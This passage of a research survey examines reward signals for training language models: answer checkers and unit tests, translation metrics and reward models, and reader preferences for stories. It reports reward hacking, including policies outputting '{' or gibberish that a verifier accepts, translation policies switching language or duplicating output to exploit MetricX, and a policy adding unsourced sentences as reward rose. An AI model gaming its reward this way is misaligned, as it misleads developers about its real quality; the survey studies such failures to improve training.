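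Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, checking a competition problem only requires comparing answers, and thorough tests can check code without anyone reading it. Other tasks remain slow to check despite preparation. Wei notes that checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years.

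His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years, and nearly all of those benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without meeting them. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so the evidence would look much the same if AI had improved just as fast on those tasks.

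Some of the conditions are also harder to meet than others. An AI judge can quickly score thousands of lighthouse stories in parallel and rank them, but there is no agreement on what a good story is.

A more practical objection is that checking one honest attempt is easier than checking whatever training produces. Wei gives the example of a website, which a layperson can quickly confirm is working. But they wouldn't notice if the site stored passwords unencrypted, so training on their approval wouldn't teach a model to encrypt them.

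### How checkers err on home ground

Mathematics should suit answer checkers better than any other subject. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a strong open reasoning model's answers to problems from four training sets. The reference verdicts came from GPT-4o, which was given the answer key. They agreed closely with the verdicts of two people on 1,000 examples (Cohen's kappa was 0.93).

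The checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 0.99. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93 depending on the checker, and fell to 0.78 for one of them on the hardest set. One checker rejected 45° because the answer key had π/4. On general-science questions, precision stayed at 0.98 or above, but recall was 0.35 to 0.58. A checker with a recall of 0.47 has a Youden's $J$ of at most 0.47, even if it never accepts a wrong answer.

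The checker's recall was lower on answers from strong reasoning models than on answers from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models solve. A checker can therefore get worse during training as the model being trained improves, even if nobody changes the checker.

Much of the error comes from how people configure the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key. The audit also found a rare false positive in which one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, so it would pass 40,801 for 17 × 2,400.

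*TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses it audited were correct and should have been rewarded. This is a share of rejected responses, whereas a false-negative rate would be a share of correct ones. TinyV has a small language model recheck every answer the rules reject, which raised results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, accepting a faulty program if none of their inputs exposes the fault. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training by running a small coding model on 250 Python tasks, with five training runs of 400 steps for each of two rewards. One reward required a program to pass the original tests, about three per task. The other used about 105 different tests per task instead.

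The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two sets of runs differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. About 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the larger suite had real bugs. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and their share didn't grow during training, so the model seems to have kept its old mistakes without learning to exploit the tests. Zhang limits the claims to short runs on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Stronger systems may find more to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 28.5% of tasks sampled from a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests.

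A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, which a strict rule might miss, but it usually accepts too many wrong answers. In one comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Their $J$ scores were 0.90 and 0.50, respectively. Some models are too strict instead, such as a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

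Huang and colleagues combined rules with a model, consulting the model only when the rules rejected an answer. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model checking those answers, the trained policy averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 with rules alone. They then fine-tuned the same model to verify answers. It became more accurate on fixed examples, but after about 450 steps of policy training, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the answers worsened. The policy had learned to produce a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier could accept as correct.

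The model without fine-tuning had a similar flaw and accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols, such as "{", that the researchers gave it in place of answers. Its policy never exploited this flaw during training, and Huang and colleagues suggest the policy may have been too weak to find it.

Another verifier, xVerify, gives its verdict without reasoning first, and almost none of these tricks worked on it. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to affect the verdict. But skipping the reasoning doesn't always prevent hacking. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, policies also hacked the non-reasoning judges, which had no reference answer to compare responses with.

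### Longer answers and the limit of matching

A longer answer gives a checker more chances to reject something correct. Suppose a correct answer makes ten points, and a checker recognises each with a probability of 0.95, regardless of how the policy words it. If the checker's errors are independent and it requires all ten points, it accepts $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of correct answers. With thirty points, it accepts 21%. Loosening the comparison raises these figures but also makes the checker accept more wrong answers. Longer answers can also be partly right, which a verdict of 1 or 0 can't represent.

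Most answers used in RLVR are very short. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that reference answers average 1 word in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1.3 words in MATH. In their own collection of exam questions, rules could check the answers to only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions from other subjects.

To use the rest, they trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The verifier takes the question, the last step of the response and the reference answer, and classifies whether the two answers match. The reward can be a yes or no, or the probability the verifier assigns to a match, so that a doubtful case gets partial reward.

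The main test used college-level multiple-choice exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including law, medicine and economics. Su and colleagues removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write the answer. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 15.0% before training. Training with a rule that looked for the reference answer inside the response raised this to 24.2–26.3%, depending on the RL algorithm. Training with the trained verifier raised it to 27.3–31.2%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct itself scored 22.6%.

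As the number of training questions grew from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. The rule itself may have caused part of this drop, since a response that lists several candidate answers is more likely to contain the right one.

This is the strongest extension of answer checking so far, but its evaluation has a weakness. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the final tests and had also served as the verifier's teacher, so a policy that learned to score well with the verifier may have learned to score well with the grader too. GPT-4o agreed closely with the grader, and in the version published in 2026, Su and colleagues report that strong models also agree with people when they have a reference answer. The grading is therefore probably sound for ordinary answers, but this agreement is weaker evidence for answers from a policy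 trained against the verifier.

Matching an answer against a reference works only when all good answers mean the same thing. Every correct answer to an exam question is equivalent to the reference, but two excellent lighthouse stories are not equivalent, so a verifier that compared one against the other would have to reject it. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) objects that work of this kind has only covered short answers of about ten words. Su and colleagues' mathematics references are longer, averaging 34 to 54 words, but much of that is explanation or answers to sub-questions, and the verifier still checks for a matching result. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) recasts open-ended tasks as multiple-choice questions because they lack an unambiguous correct answer.

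### Scoring part of a text

Most writing tasks have some part that a program can score.

| Task | What a program can score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 | Whether the answer is 408 | Whether the working makes sense |
| A sonnet | The fourteen lines and, roughly, rhyme and metre | Whether the poem is worth reading |
| A summary | Whether each claim agrees with the source, with a language model's help | Whether it covers what matters and reads well |
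| A proof in prose | Each step, once someone has translated it into Lean | Whether the translation is faithful and the prose explains anything |
| A lighthouse story | The word count and the presence of a keeper | Nearly everything a reader cares about |

What training does to the unscored part depends on how it varies with the scored part. Let $f(y)$ be the checker's score for an output and $q(y)$ some other quality, such as a poem's worth. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\eta f(y)}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For a small step $\eta$, the average of $q$ then changes at the rate

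$$\left.\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[q]\right|_{\eta=0} = \operatorname{Cov}(f, q)$$

across the outputs the policy currently writes. This is exact for a policy that can adjust each output's probability separately and only a rough guide for a neural network, where a change to one output affects others.

Suppose a checker gives a sonnet 1 if it has fourteen lines and 0 otherwise, and half of a policy's sonnets earn a 1. If the policy pads or cuts poems to reach fourteen lines, readers might rate those poems 5 out of 10 on average and the others 6. The covariance between the reward and the readers' ratings is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (5 − 6) = −0.25, so rewarding the line count makes the poems worse. If both groups had the same average rating, rewarding the line count would not change the poems' average quality. Once every poem has fourteen lines, they all earn the same reward, which gives the policy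 no further training signal.

Rewards for summaries can fail in the same way. If the reward is the share of a summary's claims that agree with the source, the safest summary is one obvious sentence. Developers can also require the summary to cover the important facts, but someone has to decide which facts those are, and that is a large part of what makes summarizing hard.

The weak point in checking proofs is the translation of the problem into a formal statement. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that found some formal statements that were vacuous and others that were impossible to prove. They also describe a system that automatically translates answers into formal statements and then proves them. Its precision was 84.5%, well below that of the rules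 that compare numbers.

Even for a problem as simple as 17 × 24, checking the final answer verifies only part of the response. If the developer also wants sound reasoning, a response that reaches 408 through two mistakes that cancel out is a false positive.

### What happens to the abilities nobody checks

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how training on checkable tasks affects chat performance. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on 5,000 prompts per run. They kept the RL algorithm the same and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward. The figures are percentages, showing accuracy for MATH-500 and AI-judged win rates for the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

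| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule-based checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Model-based verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Rewarding correct mathematics improved chat a great deal here, though from a very low starting point, and some of the gain may come from learning to respond to a request at all. Chat performance then levelled off far below what a reward model achieved on chat prompts. More checkable data didn't close the gap. A model that other researchers trained on 230,000 questions from many subjects scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

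The prompts mattered as well as the reward. Replacing the checker with a reward model, while keeping the same mathematics problems, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 4.4 points, presumably because responses to such problems differ little except in their answers.

The size of the chat gap is uncertain because Yin and colleagues used models for both the reward and the final judgment, with no human judges, and those models may favor the same kinds of responses. Policies trained with the reward model also wrote longer responses, although a gap of 77.0 to 62.8 remained on Arena-Hard after the benchmark's correction for length and formatting.

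The results in the mathematics column fit poorly with a strict reading of Wei's law. Training on chat prompts with a reward model that had no answer key improved mathematics scores almost as much as training with the checker. On the hardest competition problems, training with the checker gave a slightly higher score, 14.3% against 11.7%. One reason for caution is that some Qwen models have improved on MATH-500 even with random rewards.

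Models that can already chat have less to gain. In the RLVR stage of Tülu 3, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, rose by only 1.6 points. *VerIF* (2025), which applied RL to instructions with checkable constraints, found no general decline and some improvement on MT-Bench, another chat test. Learning to reason before answering doesn't seem to hurt writing either. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), models that reasoned first and were trained with a reward model scored 1.5 to 4 points higher on average than models that answered directly, and were usually better at creative writing too.

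Other abilities do get worse. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that open reasoning models became less accurate at perceiving images and less faithful to the input, and warns that the risk grows in long training runs without a safeguard such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) found that Llama and Gemma models improved at skills they had been bad at but got worse at some they had mastered, while Qwen models lost much less. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes an "RLVR tax", which includes less willingness to decline a question, poorly calibrated confidence and less exact instruction-following.

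Errors in the checker can add to the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with noisy rewards in which a small Llama model's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy that solves a problem in every rollout can later forget how to solve it. The problem no longer contributes to the update, but updates from other problems still change the policy, and the forgetting can happen even while average accuracy holds steady or rises. Qin and colleagues bring mastered problems back before the forgetting builds up, so that a failed attempt produces a signal again. Updates from mathematics problems could also make a policy worse at writing a lighthouse story, but bringing the story prompt back would help only if something could score the result.

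## Translation under the three kinds of feedback

Translations are harder to check than arithmetic but easier to check than stories. The source text fixes what a translation has to mean, so some outputs are plainly wrong, but it leaves much of the wording open. "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof" can become "It's all Greek to me" or "I don't understand a word of it", but not the literal "I only understand train station". Researchers were scoring translations automatically long before anyone trained chatbots with RL, so there is more evidence about translation than about most free-form text.

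### Counting shared words

The best-known automatic score is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues proposed in 2002. A program compares a translation with a reference text and counts how many of its single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\; e^{1-r/c}\big)\,\big(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\big)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that match the reference, $c$ is the length of the translation and $r$ is the length of the reference. The first factor lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference. Without it, a policy could score well by writing only the few words it was sure of.

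Take "It's all Greek to me" as the reference, and suppose the policy writes "It's all Greek to you". Four of its five words match, as do three of its four word pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so the score is

$$\Big(\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^{1/4} = 0.2^{1/4} \approx 0.67$$

"I don't understand a word of it" shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0. BLEU's signal is misleading here because the wrong translation scores higher than the right one. The signal is also flat, because "I only understand train station" scores 0 too. A second reference would raise the score of one more good translation, but it would not help "I haven't a clue what you're on about".

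Researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set, where some of these accidents average out. In RL, each output needs its own score, so the accidents affect the reward directly. Like a verifiable reward, BLEU uses a program and an answer key, but matching the key isn't the same as translating correctly. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recalls that early RL systems trained on word-overlap scores like BLEU learned to write disfluent text that scored well.

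### What translators mark

A translator sees at once that "you" is wrong. The most detailed scheme for recording such judgments is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator who reads both languages marks each stretch of text that contains an error, names the error's type, such as accuracy or style, and grades its severity. A common version deducts one point for a minor error, five for a major error, and 25 for a text that no longer counts as a translation. "It's all Greek to you" would probably lose five points for its last word.

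Translators answer a narrower question under MQM, but their answers can still differ. Two translators may both reject "I only understand train station" but mark different words or choose different severities. One may deduct a point from "I haven't a clue what you're on about" for being too informal, while the other deducts nothing. As in *PrivacyAlign*, they will probably agree more on which translation is better than on what is wrong with each.

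Annotating every error is also slow. Error span annotation (ESA) takes less work because the annotator marks each error and its severity but not its type, then gives an overall score from 0 to 100. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2026) planned a contrastive form of human evaluation for its 2026 comparison of competing systems. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes this method, in which people rate several translations of the same text at once. It would suit GRPO, but people can't rate every rollout.

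### Scores learned from translators

Researchers therefore train models to predict the ratings. COMET reads the source, the translation and a reference. xCOMET also detects error spans, and MetricX predicts a penalty on the MQM scale, from 0 for a perfect translation to −25. Both can work without a reference, which is called quality estimation (QE). With QE, any text in the source language can serve as a training prompt, even if nobody has ever translated it. (Translating the output back and comparing it with the source also needs no reference, but that belongs with the reconstruction rewards discussed later.)

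Gehrmann argues that such metrics and reward models are much the same thing. Both take a text and return a number that should match human judgment, although reward models usually cover many more tasks. He found that fewer than 10% of the citations in either field are to work in the other. To show why this matters, he tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter QE model from 2022, on a reward-model benchmark that had included no translation metric. The task is to pick which of two translations people had rated higher. The table compares CometKiwi with the two best models from the original benchmark by the percentage of correct choices on the hard pairs, whose human ratings were close.

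| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |
| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |

The small metric does better on translation into Chinese, about the same into German, and clearly worse into English, where guessing would give 50. Some of the errors may come from noise in the ratings, since people also find close pairs hard to judge.

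I think the more important consequence is that the reward still comes from human judgment. A COMET or MetricX score is a prediction of how past annotators would have rated a translation, even though it is computed as automatically as a unit test result. Training on it is RLHF with indirect human feedback, and the reward inherits the annotators' noise, their blind spots and the limits of the texts they rated.

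Idioms are one of those limits. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) paired English sentences containing idioms with a literal and an idiomatic translation in nine languages. They scored both versions with eleven quality-estimation metrics and ten language-model judges. Most of these systems gave the literal versions higher average scores. Only the two larger MetricX-24 models and Gemma-4-31B consistently scored the idiomatic versions higher, and only Gemma-4-31B reliably ranked passages that mixed the two.

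One test sentence is "it's all Greek to me", translated into Greek. The idiomatic translation says that the instructions look Chinese, while the literal one says that they are Greek, which a Greek reader could take to mean that they are easy to follow.

The rankings rest on few expressions, since seven of the nine languages had only 15 idiom sentences each, which the researchers recombined into longer passages. They also didn't train a policy, but a policy can learn to produce literal wording, so it could exploit this error. Developers can tell an AI judge what to look for. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) instructs its judge to give one point out of five to a translation that renders only an idiom's literal meaning. The instructions also name the idiom, so a person or a system has to identify it first.

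### Training against a quality estimator

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve translation for languages with few existing translations, where QE is the obvious reward. They found that MetricX gave high scores to several kinds of output that no translator would accept. For a French-to-German translation, a French paraphrase scored −0.37, an Italian translation −0.35 and a German translation with added content −0.29, all almost perfect. An MQM annotator could give the French paraphrase the full 25-point penalty.

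Training amplified these errors. The researchers used GRPO to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model, with MetricX as the only reward. The share of its outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, exploited the metric differently by writing every translation twice, which the larger models never did. MetricX can accept a reference as extra input, so it apparently scored the second copy as a perfectly matching reference.

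Their method, WALAR, combines three scores. A language detector checks whether the output is in the requested language. MetricX estimates its quality, $r_{\text{qe}}$. A word aligner then looks for pairs of source and target words with similar meanings. If the source has $m$ words, the translation has $n$ and the aligner finds $k$ pairs, the alignment score is

$$r_{\text{wa}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{k}{n}, \quad R = \frac{k}{m}$$

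Added content lowers $P$ and omitted content lowers $R$. The total reward is −25 if the translation is in the wrong language and $r_{\text{qe}} + 20\,r_{\text{wa}}$ otherwise. The detector also masks passages copied from another language, because copied words align perfectly with themselves.

The table shows what each part contributed. The last two columns are averages for translation into a set of major languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words, and any output in the wrong language counts as a complete failure in the xCOMET scores.

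| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| All three | 4.44% | 65.2 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

Human reference translations averaged 62.0 tokens. With only the language check added, xCOMET rose by more than three points while spBLEU fell by five, so xCOMET seems not to have penalized most of the padding. Adding the word alignment brought the translations close to the references in length and restored the spBLEU score.

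All three trained models improved on average in the full test of 1,414 language directions. LLaMAX's average spBLEU rose from 17.27 to 19.49, and its average score from Gemini 3 Flash, an AI judge that saw the references, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. The spBLEU gain warrants some caution because the alignment score and BLEU both favour translations that stay close to the words of the source or reference.

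The human evaluation is therefore the best evidence. Native speakers compared translations from before and after training, shown in no fixed order. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the starting model in 24%, and called 34% ties. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. These results confirm an improvement, but people checked only two directions, and only English to Kannada is among the 1,414.

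The word alignment may also bring back the problem with idioms. Suppose the aligner pairs all four words of "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof" with words in "I only understand train station". $P$ is then 4/5, $R$ is 1, and the alignment is worth 17.8 points. If it pairs only "Ich" with "me" in "It's all Greek to me", the alignment is worth 4.4 points. MetricX would have to score the idiomatic version more than 13 points higher to make up the difference. A reward for covering every word favours literal translation, though a real aligner may find more pairs in the idiomatic version, and Liu and colleagues didn't test idioms separately.

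### Retraining the reward model against the policy

WALAR corrects errors that the researchers had already noticed. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to correct new errors as they appeared. They worked on subtitles for the Chinese video platform Bilibili, which are colloquial and often best translated freely. They trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's English translations to those of Qwen2.5-7B, the policy they wanted to improve.

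The reward model chose correctly 99.5% of the time, but the policy trained on it began to add sentences that weren't in the source, even as the reward kept rising. The policy ended up worse than a model that had only imitated GPT-4o's translations. By GPT-4o's ratings, the policy's translations approached the quality of GPT-4o's own and then got worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reward model having seen only weak translations from the untrained policy. The 99.5% accuracy may also mean that the reward model had learned to recognise GPT-4o's habits, which is easier than judging a translation.

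RIVAL alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. After each round of policy training, the researchers collect the policy's new translations and retrain the reward model to score them below GPT-4o's, while keeping some older examples in the training data. Translations that exploited the old reward model thus become examples of bad translation for the new one. The researchers then train the policy against the updated reward model.

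GPT-4o's average rating of the subtitles was 3.13 for the untrained policy, 3.46 for the policy that had imitated GPT-4o, and 3.68 after the first retraining. After the second retraining, the rating fell to 3.53, while CometKiwi's score rose slightly. Because GPT-4o both wrote the target translations and graded the results, this is RLAIF, and the gains partly measure how much the policy had come to resemble GPT-4o.

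Li and colleagues suspected that the reward model's preferences left the policy too much freedom, so they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. On Chinese-to-English data from WMT, the final policy scored 33.42 BLEU with this prediction and 26.73 without it. Its CometKiwi scores were 73.61 and 73.28. Rewarding predicted BLEU naturally raises BLEU, so the nearly unchanged CometKiwi score gives little reason to think the translations were much better.

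### Corrections of an older system

Translation companies also have a kind of human feedback that story writers rarely produce. Translators routinely correct machine output before publication, and each correction gives a pair of texts, the machine output and the corrected version. These pairs soon go out of date, even though they look like ideal data for DPO.

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Amazon, whose systems translate millions of segments a month. The paper calls collecting fresh post-edits for every new model "prohibitively expensive". The old post-edits correct a weaker system's output, and translators change only what they must, so the edited translation is often worse overall than the new model's own output. It may still be better in one respect, such as following the company's style guide.

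DPO only widens the gap in probability between the two texts in a pair, and it can do this by making an inferior post-edit more likely. StalePO lowers the probability of both texts, and lowers that of the uncorrected one more. It also penalises the model for making its own original translation less likely, and it limits drift at every token. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 24,000 English-to-Hindi post-edits selected for improvements in style and punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked new translations for seven kinds of error. The share that passed all seven checks rose by 14.9 percentage points with StalePO and changed by −0.4 with DPO, which is within the noise.

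Professional translators applied the same seven checks to 2,000 segments and found a gain of 13.8 points. They agreed with the AI judge overall, but found that fluency improved by 37.3 points, compared with the judge's 16.5. Both found that accuracy fell, by 3.5 points in the translators' checks and 5.4 in the judge's. The gain therefore came from more natural, conversational Hindi, which the style guide required, with some loss of accuracy. BLEU would have measured this gain poorly, because it lowers the score for a correct conversational word that differs from the post-edit. For English to Turkish, with unselected post-edits, the AI judge found a gain of 4.6 points, which no translators checked.

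### When the metric has already been the target

A metric can stop being a good evaluator even without RL. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used a QE version of COMET to pick one of several candidate translations produced by a system. The chosen translations scored higher on COMET than the system's ordinary ones in every setting, but people rated them markedly lower.

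Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones. The scores then lose their correlation with human judgments. Pombal and colleagues studied the use of metrics to select training data and to choose among candidate outputs, and found strong distortion even in metrics that were not optimised directly. Using a different metric for the final test is therefore not enough if both metrics were trained on similar ratings. WALAR's reward came from MetricX, which is a reason to discount its gains on xCOMET.

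The 2025 WMT competition invited systems for 30 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used automatic metrics and warned that it might favour systems that had used such metrics to choose their outputs. A ranking based on human evaluation replaces it where the two differ. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate all submitted systems except obvious outliers, instead of dropping weak ones based on automatic scores.

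WMT (2026) also ranks automatic evaluators by how well their scores correlate with human ESA scores. One entrant, described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3 and human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Post-editing may produce more polished text, or the evaluator may be biased toward text that resembles machine output. Only human ratings can show which explanation is right. The WMT 2026 references can't, because they are themselves post-edited or automatically selected machine translations.

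Metrics can also fail on texts unlike their training data. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) covers 60 machine translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek. His medical and philosophical prose is difficult in some of the same ways as a novel. Human evaluators scored the translations using MQM, giving one 95.7 out of 100 and another, of a different passage, 25.3. COMET gave the same two translations 75.7 and 75.6.

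Training depends on how COMET orders the translations of a passage, because GRPO rescales the scores. On one passage, the evaluators gave the three systems' translations 65.8, 21.8 and 0, and COMET ranked them in the same order, with scores of 74.7, 74.0 and 73.3. On another, the evaluators gave 54.1, 36.0 and 25.3, but COMET gave 72.5, 64.6 and 75.6. If those three translations had been rollouts for one prompt, GRPO would have most reinforced the one the evaluators scored lowest.

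## Creative writing under the three kinds of feedback

Creative writing is the hardest case for all three kinds of feedback. Anyone who knows German can prove that "I only understand train station" is a bad translation by comparing it with the original, but a story has no source text or answer key, and two competent readers can disagree about it without either having missed anything. Readers can still say which of two stories they prefer, but a developer needs to know which qualities people are responding to before deciding whether a reward captures those qualities.

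### What could make one story better

Suppose a policy writes two lighthouse stories. In one, the keeper's name changes from Tom to Jim halfway through, and all the characters speak in the same stiff sentences. A careful reader can find these faults of craft by reading that story alone, and most readers would agree that they are faults.

The other story is well made and ends by revealing that the keeper has been dead all along. How original this ending is depends on how many other stories have used it, so a scorer can't judge originality without knowing what else has been written, including the policy's other rollouts.

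Readers who agree about craft and originality may still choose differently because one likes plain sentences and another likes lyrical ones. Careful raters make fewer mistakes about craft, and well-read raters are better at recognising originality, but neither quality resolves a difference in taste, so the developer has to decide whose taste to train on. A preference label doesn't record whether craft, originality or taste decided the choice, so a reward model learns whatever mixture its raters applied.

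### Whose judgment to train on

Different groups of readers can reach opposite verdicts on whether human or AI writing is better. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from American creative-writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the same task. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human excerpts with AI ones without knowing which was which.

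The trained readers agreed with each other moderately on writing quality (a kappa of 0.41), and the general readers hardly at all (0.08). If chance agreement is about 50%, two trained readers agreed about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%. By the formula used earlier for noisy raters, it would take 2.4 times as many labels from the trained readers as from perfect raters, and more than 12 times as many from the general readers. The formula doesn't separate mistakes from differences in taste.

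Trained readers also tended to reject the AI excerpt, while general readers slightly favoured it. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.13 for trained readers, which corresponds to choosing the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, and 1.82 for general readers, which corresponds to about 57%. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have pushed a policy towards prose that trained readers reject nearly three times out of four.

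*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion study of the same 28 experts and 131 lay judges, examined the reasons people gave for their preferences. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often chose the text that was easier to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. Clarity matters, but current models seldom lack it, so a policy has less to learn from readers who mainly reward it.

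The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Trained readers now preferred the AI excerpt for quality 58% of the time, and general readers 70%. An AI-text detector that had flagged 97% of the earlier AI excerpts flagged 3% of the new ones. The improvement came from imitating good books, without preference data, a judge or a verifier. This suggests that the original model wrote weak prose more because of habits reinforced in training than because it lacked ability.

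The test favoured the fine-tuned model in one respect, because it had been trained on everything the author had published and the human writers were imitating someone else's voice. The test also used short excerpts, which don't show whether a model can sustain a plot.

### Learning from readers' votes

Online communities judge stories for free. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to a prompt and others vote for the ones they like. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers paired two stories only if the one with more votes had appeared later. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the winner needed a clear lead. The longer story won in 65% of the resulting pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs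 for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

These rules mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on far more pairs, but without the timing rule, levelled off at 65% accuracy. With the timing rule but no length correction, it levelled off at 70% and usually chose the longer story.

The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner 73% of the time, and two small open models did so 58% and 60% of the time. Reward models trained on the forum's pairs reached 78%, whether they scored each story or read both and answered "A" or "B". Training the second type to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

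These percentages measure how well a model predicts the votes of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while losers often felt dry or confusing. Grammatical errors rarely explained a loss. A quiet lighthouse story might do badly on the forum but well in a literary magazine. The trained models had learned from tens of thousands of examples of the forum's taste, so part of their five-point lead over Claude may reflect familiarity with it.

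All the stories in the benchmark came from the forum, but during training a reward model scores the policy's own writing. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used a trained reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring stories. Between 10 and 13 crowdworkers judged each pair, choosing the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs.

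The 57% is more informative than the 78% for anyone planning to train a policy. The 57% also comes from the two extremes of a large group, and most rollouts are closer together than that. But disagreement among the crowdworkers limits how high it can go.

### When the obvious faults are gone

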